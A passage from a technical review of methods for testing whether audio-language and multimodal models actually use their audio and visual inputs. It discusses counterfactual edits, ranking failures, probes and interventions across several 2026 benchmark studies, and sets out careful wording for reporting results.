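Removing the creak lowered the margin by about 0.75, so the model passes a test that checks only whether its confidence drops. But removing the footsteps lowered the margin by 2.75. The model was more confident that there was a creak when the recording contained only the footsteps (a margin of 2.87) than when it contained only the creak (0.88). H is therefore 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99, a clear failure.

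Changing the model's threshold for answering "yes" cannot correct this. To get "no" for the version without the creak, the threshold would have to be at least 2.87, but the model would then also answer "no" for the creak alone. If the margin without the creak had been 0.50, the model would still have wrongly answered "yes", but any threshold between 0.50 and 0.88 would have sorted all three versions correctly.

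### How often the ranking fails

Zhang and colleagues built 3,456 mixtures from 192 clips of everyday sounds, varying the signal-to-noise ratio, the amount of overlap and the number of competing sounds. Eight open models correctly answered "yes" 18,911 times when asked whether a sound was present in a complete mixture. In 27.3% of these cases, the model still answered "yes" after the sound was removed, which fails an ordinary sensitivity test. For most of those answers, a different threshold would have correctly separated the mixture with the sound from the one without it.

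Ranking failures made up 6.3% of the correct answers. In 42.5% of the failures, the model's confidence had dropped when the sound in question was removed, so a tester who looked only for a drop would have missed those failures. Checking the answer after the removal catches 89.1% of the failures, but it doesn't distinguish them from errors that a new threshold could fix.

The 6.3% is therefore the share with a particularly serious fault, and the 27.3% is closer to what a user would notice. The threshold that fixes an error can differ between mixtures, and a user who has only the original recording cannot find it.

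| Model | Correct answers about mixtures | Ranking failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 84.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 74.4% | 9.1% |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 68.4% | 15.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.4% | 3.5% |

The most accurate model didn't have the fewest failures. But each model's failure rate is calculated only from its own correct answers, so Audio Flamingo 3's rate may be low partly because it correctly answered "yes" for fewer of the difficult mixtures.

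For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also scored simple artificial detectors. One that responded only to the combined loudness of the sounds had a ranking failure in 45.0% of cases. The audio-language models clearly do better.

Failures became more common when the rival sounds were louder. Among answers that were correct at all three SNRs, the failure rate rose from 4.9% at +5 dB to 8.4% at −5 dB. To check that changes in total loudness weren't responsible, Zhang and colleagues turned each edited recording back up to the original mixture's level. The rate still rose, from 5.2% to 8.0%. The failure rate also rose, from 4.0% to 8.3%, when they added a second rival sound but kept the rivals' combined power the same.

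Failure rates differed widely between kinds of sound. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the 49 kinds by failure rate, the rate was 22.3% for the worst fifth and 0.8% for the best fifth. A large gap remained when they replaced the clips in these two groups with other recordings of the same kinds of sound (17.3% and 1.6%), which suggests that it didn't come from just a few difficult clips.

Two listeners confirmed that each of the 192 clips contained the right sound and no other sound they could name. A sound that is clear on its own can still be hard to hear under two louder ones, so people might also make some of these errors at −5 dB.

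### Does counterfactual training help?

One of the eight models was a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B trained with AHA, a method meant to make models rely more on the audio. In *AHA*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pair each recording with a correct description and a plausible false one, which might swap two events, change a count or include a sound that isn't in the recording. They call these training examples counterfactual, although the recordings themselves are not edited. A language model writes the false descriptions and people choose the most convincing. Training then makes the correct description more likely and the false one less likely.

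On Chen and colleagues' own test, the rate of errors about the order of events fell from 30.5% to 15.9%, and the rate for counts and durations fell from 69.6% to 52.6%. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on the benchmark MMAU and 1.6 on the benchmark MMAR. Chen and colleagues' test uses recordings from the same collection as the training data, and a language model judges the answers by comparing them with written captions. In one case, the language model marked "people laughing" as wrong because the caption used the words "chuckle or chortle".

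TRACE found that AHA training didn't improve ranking. On 2,466 mixtures for which both versions of the model answered correctly, the failure rate was 3.1% both before and after training, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.5 to 0.4 points. The trained model also gave fewer correct answers about the complete mixtures, 72.0% compared with 78.6% before training. Learning to prefer a true description of a fixed recording apparently didn't teach the model to respond better when a sound is removed, though AHA may still help with order and counting, which TRACE doesn't test.

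*ATTEST* (2026) describes a training method that corrupts random stretches of a recording to remove the original sounds, then has the model describe the result. If the model reports an event in a corrupted stretch, the method penalises it for reporting the same event in that stretch of the original recording. This targets events that the model would report whether or not it could hear them. The method can also penalise a true report, if the model hears a dog in the original but would have guessed "dog" from the rest of the recording.

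## Do models respond to changes in tone of voice and in a video's soundtrack?

The sentence "You moved my appointment" can sound angry or pleasantly surprised, and a transcript doesn't show which. Most questions about speech concern the words, so a model can answer many of them from the words alone. To test whether it uses anything else, the tester keeps the words the same, changes how they are spoken, and asks a question whose gold answer depends on that change.

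A test can change the emotion, emphasis, speaker or timing in a recording. "I ordered the blue one" is a complaint about the colour if the stress falls on "blue", and a claim to the item if it falls on "I". A model that uses only the words can't interpret both recordings correctly.

### Two readings and two replies

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests audio-language models as judges, which developers use to rate voice assistants' spoken replies because human raters cost more. Paralinguistic evidence is everything in a voice besides the words, such as tone, pitch and rhythm.

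The test uses 189 sentences whose wording suits several emotions. A speech synthesiser read each sentence in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Recordings by actors already existed, but Miller and colleagues found that the actors often failed to convey the emotion clearly. For each sentence, a language model then wrote two replies, one suited to each reading, without naming the emotion.

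In the main format, the judge receives one reading and both replies, and picks the better reply. In the matching format, it receives both readings and both replies, and matches each reply to its reading. Guessing gives 50% in either format. The table shows the accuracy of six of the eleven judges, with and without an instruction to focus only on tone of voice.

| Judge | One reading | One reading, told to use tone | Matching | Matching, told to use tone |
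|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.2% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 60.1% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 58.7% | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Voxtral Small | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 50.0% | 47.1% | 51.7% | 54.1% |

Without the instruction, no judge did much better than chance on a single reading. The Gemini models could clearly tell the readings apart when given both, but made little use of the difference when given only one. An assistant's developer would normally give the judge one recording at a time, so the matching score greatly overstates how useful the judge would be.

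Part of this gap may come from the format. Suppose a judge prefers the more sympathetic reply whatever the tone. When given one reading at a time, it picks that reply both times and scores 50%. In the matching format, it has to assign each reply to a different reading, so its preference cancels out and even a faint response to the tone can decide the match. Miller and colleagues concluded from another model's ratings that the replies were balanced in quality. But in at least half of the pairs, the two replies differed by at least one point on a five-point scale for relevance, and the same was true for naturalness, so a judge could still prefer one reply regardless of tone.

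People also found some of these readings difficult. Five annotators, who judged one reading at a time, scored between 62% and 100%. The lowest scores came from non-native speakers of English. The annotator with the lowest score did slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro did with the instruction.

A second task gives clearer evidence against the judges. It uses 500 pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant, with an average of about ten turns per conversation. Both conversations in a pair have the same words, but the user becomes upset at a different point in each, after a different failure by the assistant. The right final reply addresses the failure that upset the user. Annotators scored 88% to 92%, while the eleven judges scored 47% to 55%, even when the prompt told them that the user's emotion would change and that they should consider why.

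### Which step goes wrong?

A judge that picks the wrong reply may have misidentified the emotion, or it may have identified it correctly but failed to match it to the right reply. Miller and colleagues added two questions about each item to distinguish these explanations. In the first, the judge chooses between two names for the emotion in the recording. In the second, it is given the transcript and the correct emotion in writing, and chooses the better reply.

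Gemini 3 Pro answered both of these questions correctly but still chose the wrong reply to the recording in 19% of the single-sentence cases. This was 26% of the cases in which it answered both correctly, which implies that it did so in about 73% of the single-sentence cases. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion.

Guessing is enough to explain some of these results. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, chose the wrong reply in 51% of the cases where it had answered both questions correctly, which is about what guessing would produce. Each question has only two options, so a judge that can't recognise the emotion will still name it correctly half the time. The 19% for Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably includes some cases where it guessed the emotion.

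Synthetic speech doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with the actors' recordings of the single sentences, each model's mix of failures and successes hardly changed.

### Giving a sentence to another speaker

The correct answer can depend on who is speaking as well as on their tone. Suppose someone opens a meeting with "Good morning, everyone" and later says "See you tomorrow". The model is asked for the first thing said by the person who said "See you tomorrow". If an editor changes the voice saying "Good morning, everyone" to another participant's, the transcript stays the same but the correct answer changes.

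Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, made 580 edited pairs like this from real meetings and online videos. They used a voice-cloning program to re-speak one sentence in another speaker's voice. They kept the result only if speech-recognition software transcribed every word correctly, a second program rated the voice as similar enough to the intended speaker's, and human annotators agreed that it sounded like the same person. Each question has five options, so a model that guesses would answer a given version correctly 20% of the time and both versions correctly 4% of the time.

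The table compares two skills: matching a quoted sentence to one of five voice samples, and working out which other words came from the same person. Gemini 3.1 Pro has its largest drop on the second type of question. A2R is a model that Lee and colleagues trained.

| Model | Matching a sentence to a voice | Same-person question, original | Same-person question, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 96.2% | 47.6% |
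| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4o (audio version) | 60.3% | 80.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 26.1% | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| A2R | 80.1% | 91.6% | 70.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 96.2% of the original recordings but got both versions right in only 47.6% of pairs. Its accuracy on the edited recordings must therefore have been between 47.6% and 51.4%. Testing only the originals would have suggested that it had almost mastered the task.

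Qwen3-Omni's results on unedited recordings already suggest that it used the words to judge whether the same person was speaking. It could barely match a sentence to a voice, yet it answered 59.5% of the same-person questions correctly. People tend to stay on a topic, so a model can often guess from the words alone which sentences came from the same person.

The evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain because the model matched voices very well. It may have relied on the words when they pointed to an answer, or it may have treated the cloned sentence as coming from a new speaker. A control edit that regenerates the sentence in a clone of its original speaker's voice could help distinguish these explanations.

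Lee and colleagues trained A2R from Qwen3-Omni-30B on about 60,000 questions about original and voice-swapped recordings. The model learned to write a transcript with speaker labels before answering. Its pair accuracy on same-person questions rose from 8.6% to 70.8%. Across all three types of question in the paired test, one version trained without the swapped recordings reached 43.0%, compared with 60.0% for a version trained with them.

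The gain also appeared with real rather than cloned voices. Lee and colleagues had five people record 100 conversations from other tests that require knowing who is speaking. In the 50 that ask about a speaker's stated preference, accuracy rose from 50% to 98%. But scores fell slightly on all eight parts of VoiceBench, which tests ordinary conversation with a single user. They fell by 4.0 points on MMSU, for instance, and by 0.1 on a set of reasoning problems.

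### When the speech and the text disagree

A model may receive a recording with a transcript that contains an error. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of sentences that differ in an adjective, a negation, a number or a length of time. For example, the recording might say that a man has been married three times while the transcript says twice, and the model has to choose between "three" and "two".

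The test covered two small open models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. When the text and the recording conflicted, Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time if the text came second, and 47% to 50% if it came first. It may therefore have been partly following whatever came last. Ultravox followed the text 56% to 66% of the time in either order. It followed the recording least often when the conflict concerned a number (18%) or a negation (22%).

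This measures a preference rather than an error rate, because nothing in the question indicates which source is right. Cho and colleagues treat an even split as the balanced result, but a model that always picked the first option would also split evenly, since the options are in random order. Telling the model to answer from the recording would give each question a correct answer.

Cho and colleagues also tried to make the model follow the recording more often without retraining it. They copied the model's internal activity for the recording from later layers into earlier ones, which raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%. The spoken content had evidently reached the model even when its answer followed the text.

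### Changing a video's soundtrack

A model can guess what a video's soundtrack contains from the picture alone, such as a thud when a skateboarder falls on concrete. To test whether models do this, Wen, Mo and colleagues (*When Vision Speaks for Sound*, 2026) built THUD from home videos of falls and other accidents. They kept the picture the same and made three edits to the sound.

- Shift moves the soundtrack about two seconds earlier or later. The model has to say whether sound and picture are in sync and, if they aren't, which comes first.
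- Mute replaces the soundtrack with silence. The prompt asks the model to describe the audio it hears.
- Swap replaces the soundtrack with one from another video. The prompt asks what the model sees and what it hears.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies. The columns marked "original" show how often the tested model correctly treated the unedited video as in sync, as having sound, and as having sound that fits the picture.

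| Model | Original | Shift | Original | Mute | Original | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% | 46.5% | 100% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8% | 13.7% | 100% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9% | 26.8% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100% | 1.4% | 95.1% | 0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2% | 20.1% | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
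| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% | 9.9% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

Muting the video gives the strongest evidence that models infer sound from the picture. Five of the six models failed to report the silence in more than 80% of muted videos, and according to Wen and colleagues, they nearly always described sounds that matched the picture. Ming-Omni did better, at 54.9%. Wen and colleagues also report that every model invented sounds in more than 63% of muted videos, which doesn't fit Ming-Omni's score. The prompt implies that there is something to hear, but a reliable model should still report silence.

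Such answers can be convincing. Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through an interface that sent it still frames but no audio. When asked about a video whose sound came 2.39 seconds late, the model replied that the impact sound lined up closely with the fall and that any offset was probably below 0.2 seconds.

Swap scores are harder to interpret because the prompt asks for a description, not whether the sound fits the picture. The grader looks for some sign of a mismatch in the answer and is told to assume the model found none if the answer is unclear. A model could therefore describe the new soundtrack accurately and still fail for not mentioning the mismatch. Home videos often have added music or narration, so a model might also not have classified the new soundtrack as a mismatch.

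*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) allows a more direct check. It pairs videos with soundtracks and selects the 250 pairings in which written descriptions of the sounds and pictures are least alike. Each soundtrack comes with five human-checked captions, so a tester can check whether the model's answer describes the actual sounds, whether or not it mentions a mismatch.

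The Shift results need to be compared with results on the original videos. Qwen3-Omni said "in sync" for 98% of the shifted videos, and its tendency to give that answer also explains its perfect score on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected far more shifts but wrongly reported a problem in 45% of the original videos. Wen and colleagues summarise each model by its average drop in score from originals to edits. Nemotron has the smallest drop (46.6 points), but this is partly because it did badly on the originals, so it isn't necessarily the most reliable model.

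### What the soundtrack training changed

Wen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-Omni to imitate correct answers about edited videos. They then trained it on about 10,000 pairs of answers to prefer the better one in each pair. For a shifted video, the better answer gave the times of the fall and the thud, and the worse one put both at the same time. The researchers also mixed in questions about ordinary videos to preserve the model's other skills.

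| Test | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation, THUD videos | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Synchronisation, a separate set of videos | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Video-MME (general video) | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| WorldSense (sound and picture) | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| DailyOmni (sound and picture) | 68.2% | 67.9% |

The first figure, 34.3%, is about what a model would score by always answering "in sync", because a third of the videos were unshifted. Training clearly raised the score, though the gain was less than half as large on the separate set of videos. The average score on the four general tests hardly changed.

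The reported average gain of 28 percentage points across Shift, Mute and Swap comes from a slightly different model than the general scores in the table. Training on shifted videos had barely improved the Mute and Swap scores, so Wen and colleagues added a small amount of imitation training on muted and swapped videos. The general scores come from the model before this addition, so they don't establish that the 28-point gain left general performance intact. This is worth checking because an earlier version that used only imitation training fell from 69.2% to 43.8% on Video-MME.

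The improvement was also uneven. Synchronisation alone rose by about 49 points. If that gain lasted through the extra training, the gains on Mute and Swap must have averaged about 18 points, counting both original and edited videos. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet done a full training study for those two edits.

### Blanking and swapping in music videos

In *Stochastic Parrots or True Virtuosos?*, Jensen, Hurum and Christodoulou (2026) removed or swapped both the sound and the picture in videos of musical performances. Their system, built on a 2022 design called AVST, picks each answer from a fixed list. They removed an input by setting all its values to zero, and swapped it by using the sound or picture from another performance chosen at random. They averaged the swap results over five runs.

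| Input changed | Accuracy when blanked | Accuracy when swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Picture | 66.3% | 61.1% |
| Sound | 56.1% | 51.0% |
| Both | 46.5% | 43.8% |

The system depended more on sound than on the picture. Always choosing the most common answer to each type of question would score 47.8%, so the questions alone account for much of its accuracy. For example, the answer to "Do the performers' video cues coordinate with the rhythm of the music?" is "yes" 94% of the time.

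When the sound and picture are both blank, the system has only the question, and its 46.5% accuracy is slightly below what the most common answers would score. This weakens Jensen and colleagues' suggestion that the accuracy left after changing both inputs reflects some integration of sound and picture. The swapped pictures are better evidence, because a wrong picture lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and a blank one by only 4.3. The picture therefore influenced the answers, even though the system lost little accuracy without it. The scores don't show whether the system responded correctly to the swaps, because Jensen and colleagues still graded it against the gold answers for the original performances.

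They also found that some questions labelled as needing both sound and picture could be answered from one alone. *C³PO* (2026) tries to prevent this when a language model writes the questions, by instructing the model to reject any question that someone could answer without the sound, without the picture, or from general knowledge. However, the model makes these checks only in its own reasoning, so a tester would still need to remove each input and see whether other models can answer.

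## What does an unchanged answer prove?

Suppose a model answers "three" for a photograph of three cups, and "three" again after an editor adds a fourth. If people agree that the new photograph shows four cups, and the model repeats its answers each time the tester asks, this proves only that the model's final answer for this pair did not depend on whether there were three cups or four.

Stronger conclusions, such as that the model ignored the photograph, need more evidence. The model may have used the photograph to recognise the table, or become less confident in "three" without changing its answer. It may also be able to tell a few cups from many, but not three from four. Such a model would repeat "three" here but change its answer for a table with twenty cups. The test therefore shows only that an answer is ungrounded with respect to a particular change, which the report should name.

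Repeating the questions matters because answers can vary at random. Suppose a model says "three" 60% of the time for a photograph of three cups and 30% of the time for an edited version with a fourth cup. Its answers depend on the fourth cup, but a tester who asks once about each photograph will get "three" both times in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of trials.

### Six explanations for an unchanged answer

| Explanation | Extra test | Result that supports the explanation |
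|---|---|---|
| The edit failed or was ambiguous | People answer the question for the edited photograph without seeing the original | They disagree, or they answer "three" |
| The model repeated an earlier answer | Send the edited photograph in a new conversation | The model answers "four" |
| A decision threshold hid a shift in confidence | Compare the probabilities of "three" and "four" after the edit and after a control edit | "Four" gains more probability after the real edit |
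| The answer came from the words alone | Withhold the photograph, then try photographs with very different numbers of cups | The model answers "three" every time |
| The encoder did not register the change | Enlarge the edit, and try to read the number of cups from the visual tokens | The answer changes only after a larger edit, and the tokens don't reveal the fourth cup |
| The model registered the change but did not act on it | Read the number of cups from the language model's internal activity, then strengthen that signal | The activity reveals four cups, and strengthening the signal changes the answer to "four" |

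The first two tests take little effort and work with any model, so it makes sense to start with them. In Zhu and colleagues' conversation test, some models repeated an earlier answer even though they could answer correctly in a separate request. The threshold test requires the model's probabilities. TRACE used these to show that a different threshold would have corrected most of the wrong "yes" answers after a sound was gone.

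More than one explanation can be true at once. For instance, a strong language prior may be why a model detects a fourth cup but doesn't use it in its answer.

To find out whether a model registered a change, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the model's internal activity. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used probes on four models that were shown diagrams of shapes joined by lines. The probes could read the shapes' colours, but they did badly on the direction of a line and on whether a line existed. The models' own answers to those questions were close to chance. A model like this would probably miss an edit that reverses an arrow. However, the probes were linear, meaning they add up weighted values from the activity, so they may have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

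### When the picture and the prior agree

An answer is overdetermined when two causes support it and either would be enough alone. If a model sees a yellow banana and answers "yellow", both the picture and the language prior support that answer. Removing the picture leaves the prior, so the model will still answer "yellow", even if it used the picture the first time.

A simple calculation shows how much this test can miss. Suppose the picture and the prior each add a term to the log-odds of "yellow" against "blue", and the model answers "yellow" when the total is above zero. Suppose also that a picture of a blue banana contributes as much towards "blue" as a picture of a yellow one does towards "yellow".

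| Model | Picture | Prior | Yellow banana | No picture | Blue banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | +5, "yellow" | +2, "yellow" | −1, "blue" |
| B | 1 | 4 | +5, "yellow" | +4, "yellow" | +3, "yellow" |
| C | 0 | 5 | +5, "yellow" | +5, "yellow" | +5, "yellow" |

All three models give the same answer with and without the yellow banana. The blue banana distinguishes model A, which follows the picture, from the other two. Models B and C both answer "yellow" for it, but B's log-odds fall from 5 to 3 while C's don't change. Real models may combine the two sources in more complicated ways, but the same problem arises whenever either source is enough to produce the answer.

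Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, including a blue banana. The models scored the pictured colour higher than the usual one for 58% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model. Most of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates don't describe current ones, but even these older models often used the colour in the picture. A tester could not have learned that by removing a yellow banana.

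A meaning-altering edit can therefore show that an answer is ungrounded with respect to the edited detail, provided that people have verified the new gold answer and the model reliably repeats its old one in separate requests. Removing or blanking the picture can't show that an answer given with the picture was ungrounded. If the model answers "three" with no photograph, that answer is certainly ungrounded, but its answer of "three" for the real photograph may still have been grounded. Swapping in another picture has the same limit unless the tester knows the new gold answer. Probes and the model's written reasoning can also suggest that an answer is ungrounded, but they need support from an edit.

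### Information that a model has but does not use

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (*Senses Wide Shut*, 2026) tested whether models notice a false statement about a film clip. They kept each clip the same and changed a detail in the question. In one clip, a man wears a maroon shirt and a woman in a doorway wears a red dress. The standard question mentions the maroon shirt and asks for the colour of the dress. The misleading version calls the shirt blue, and its correct answer is an option stating that a visual detail in the question is incorrect. A similar option covers false details about sound.

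The test has 500 clips of one to five minutes. Each clip has two questions about the picture, one standard and one misleading, and another two about the sound. The researchers checked all 2,000 questions against the clips. The table shows accuracy for four of the nine models.

| Model | Picture, standard | Picture, misleading | Sound, standard | Sound, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
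| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% | 69.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 53.8% | 48.6% |

Seven of the eight open models rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false sound details. Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected many more, but they also chose the rejection options too often when the question was accurate.

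The main format is somewhat unfair to the models because the dress is red, so "red" is a true answer to the misleading question too. But when Nguyen and colleagues asked directly whether each visual description was accurate, the seven models still rejected only 6% to 35% of the false descriptions.

The researchers then trained probes to tell misleading questions from standard ones, using each model's activity at the last token of the input. Guessing would give 50%. For seven of the eight open models, the probes were right about 79% to 83% of the visual questions and 67% to 70% of the sound questions. (The highest figure in the paper's summary, 86%, comes from a comparison with two standard questions for every misleading one, where always guessing "standard" would score 67%.)

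The wording of the questions explains much of this. A language model had invented the false details, and some may have been less plausible than the true ones. A classifier given only the words was right 73% of the time for visual questions and 71% for sound. Nguyen and colleagues removed the part of each model's activity that predicted the text of the question, then trained new probes on the rest. These scored 77% to 81% on visual questions, a little above the text classifier, but only 65% to 70% on sound, slightly below it. This is moderate evidence that the models registered the visual conflicts, but there is little evidence that they registered the sound conflicts.

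In the eighth model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, the probes were nearly perfect at the second layer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the output of the model's encoders. But a standard question and its misleading version come with the same clip, so the encoders' output alone can't distinguish the two. The probes may have detected an accidental difference between the two sets of inputs.

The researchers tested whether the signal could improve the answers by having a probe raise the scores of the rejection options when it detected a misleading question. Across the eight models, average accuracy rose from about 11% to 54% on misleading questions and fell from about 65% to 52% on standard ones. When they limited the drop in accuracy on standard questions to three points, average accuracy over both kinds of question still rose by 9.9 points.

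This shows that a trained classifier can extract useful information, but not that the information is about a conflict between question and clip. Except for Baichuan's, the probes in this experiment were right about 70% to 72% of the time, similar to the classifier that saw only the words. Replacing the probe with that classifier would show how much of the gain depends on the clip.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the models' ranking of the options shifted even when their final choice did not. The seven models that seldom rejected anything ranked the correct rejection option second for 23.0% of the misleading questions. They ranked the same option second for 15.2% of the standard versions, and a random ranking would give 16.7%. So some of the signal reached the final scores, but not much.

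### Readable information may have no effect

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can copy internal activity from one run into another, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls an interchange intervention. For example, they can copy activity from the run on the edited picture into the run on the original. If the model then gives the answer for the edited picture, the copied activity influences the answer.

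Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on yes/no questions about whether a picture contains an object. Zhang first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show what the answer would be if processing stopped there. In 68% to 91% of cases where the final answer was wrong, the right answer had ranked first in at least one middle layer. Zhang then copied in activity from a question with the opposite answer, but this corrected at most one of about 50 errors at any layer and position tested. Zhang concludes that the answer readable in the middle layers doesn't drive the final one.

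The answer that can be read from the middle layers may not come from the picture either. Among the errors, the middle layers showed the right answer in 95% to 100% of cases when it was "yes", but in under 5% when it was "no". The same pattern would appear if the middle layers showed "yes" for every picture.

Copying can also fail because it covers too little. Zhang copied activity at one token position at a time. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activity from a run on a picture of an object in its usual colour into a run where the object had an unusual colour. Copying activity at only the last token changed between 0% and 1% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one, while copying it at every token changed between 60% and 84%. Most of this effect came from the image tokens, so an intervention at one position can miss information that the model spreads over hundreds of positions.

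But replacing all the image tokens is nearly the same as replacing the picture. The result shows that this activity matters when a model follows the picture, but not why the model sometimes follows its prior. To investigate why, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared successes and failures. A probe read the colour with almost the same confidence in both. The overall difference in activity between the usual and unusual pictures was also similar, with success-to-failure ratios of 0.81 to 1.20. These models therefore seem to have registered the colour even when they answered with the usual one. When the researchers pushed the activity of three models towards the pictured colour, accuracy rose only slightly, by at most 3.8 points.

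### Can a probe detect answers that don't depend on the image?

In *Mirage Probes*, researchers tried to recognise such answers from the model's activity while the image was present. They first asked each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside cases where the model answered both times but with different answers or wording.

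Topic or writing style could reveal such labels. The researchers therefore had a language model rephrase each question four times, and looked for questions where rewording switched the response from one label to the other. The resulting pairs had the same image and nearly the same question. The table shows results for two models on three benchmarks combined, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
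|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the response's words | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe, activity with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe, difference between activity with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The probes in the second row beat the text classifier by seven to nine points, so the activity contains some information that the words don't. But the probes are too inaccurate for judging individual answers. Their figures are slightly inflated, because they come from whichever of three ways of averaging the activity worked best. For Ovis, the pairs supplied only 164 examples.

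The result in the last row is partly circular, although it looks much stronger than the others. The label depends on whether the responses with and without the image are alike, and this probe receives the difference in activity between those two conditions. It may only detect that the two responses are similar.

Overdetermination also affects the labels. A model that reads "yellow" from a picture of a banana, but would have guessed "yellow" without it, counts as mirage-like. The probes therefore detect that the model would have responded similarly without the image, but they don't establish that it ignored the image.

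The researchers suggest that mirages come in two forms: answers from the words alone and answers based on a picture that the model in effect invents. They base this partly on VQA-RAD, where the probes worked best. For Ovis, reading those questions lowered the probability of the correct answer on average, so they doubt that it was answering from the words. But they measured only the correct answer's probability, which a strong language prior for a wrong answer would also lower, without any invented picture. They present the two forms as a hypothesis and acknowledge they haven't tested it by intervening in the models.

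### Why a description of the image is not proof

A model's written reasoning may include "I can see three cups on the table", but the model can produce that sentence, like its answer, from the question alone. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested described pictures that nobody had sent.

Zafar, Murali and Vashist counted visual descriptions in medical answers by looking for words such as "visible" or "irregular" in phrases that weren't already in the question. They found such descriptions in 68% to 74% of responses, and 38% to 43% of responses combined a description with an unchanged answer. Dividing the second range by the first gives roughly 51% to 63% unchanged answers among responses with a description, compared with 50% to 60% among all responses, depending on the model. A description was therefore almost useless for predicting whether the answer would change.

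A right answer can also come with a wrong explanation. Nguyen and colleagues asked the eight open models to judge whether a description of a clip was true and to explain why, and another language model checked the explanations. MiniCPM-o 2.6 was right 52.1% of the time, but nearly two thirds of its right answers (33.2% of all cases) came with a faulty explanation. This is unsurprising, since guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3-Omni gave a right answer with a faulty explanation in only 1.9% of all cases. The checking model comes from the same family as Qwen3-Omni and the model that wrote the questions, so it may have favoured familiar wording.

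Descriptions become useful when the tester also edits the picture. If the tester adds a fourth cup and the model writes "I can see four cups" but still answers "three", it detected the change but didn't use it in its answer. If neither the description nor the answer changes, the description is no evidence that the model used the picture.

### What a changed answer leaves open

A model's answer may change because the model is generally unstable. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 95.4% of the accurate visual descriptions and rejected 5.8% of the false ones. When the researchers also asked it to explain its answers, it accepted 17.6% of the accurate descriptions and rejected 92.2% of the false ones. Most of its answers must have changed, even though the clips and the gold answers stayed the same, and its average accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 54.9%. Control edits are meant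 to measure this kind of change.

The model may also respond to a side effect of the edit, such as a smudge in a photograph or a click in a recording. Or it may use a shortcut that still works after the edit. If the editor adds a fourth cup on a fourth saucer, a model that counts saucers instead of cups will correctly change its answer to "four". Adding a saucer without a cup would reveal the shortcut.

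Finally, the new answer may be right by luck. If a model was right about the original and then picks at random from the other three of four options, it will be right a third of the time. With only two options, switching will always make it right. Using several different edits to the same picture makes it less likely that luck or a shortcut explains the results, because the model has to answer correctly after each edit.

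### Wording for a careful report

The claim "the model ignored the image" is rarely justified. To support it, a tester would have to make many edits to different parts of the image and find that they affect the model's probabilities no more than repeating the question does. The table suggests narrower wording for common results, assuming people have verified the edits.

| Result | Wording that the evidence supports |
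|---|---|
| The model was right about the original and reliably repeats its answer after the edit | "On this pair, the answer did not depend on whether there were three cups or four." |
| The same, and the model also gives this answer without the picture | "The language prior may explain the repeated answer." |
| The answer stays, but the correct new answer gains more probability than after a control edit | "The edit affected the model's confidence but not its answer." |
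| The answer stays, but a probe detects the edited detail | "The model's activity contained information about the change, but its answer did not follow." |
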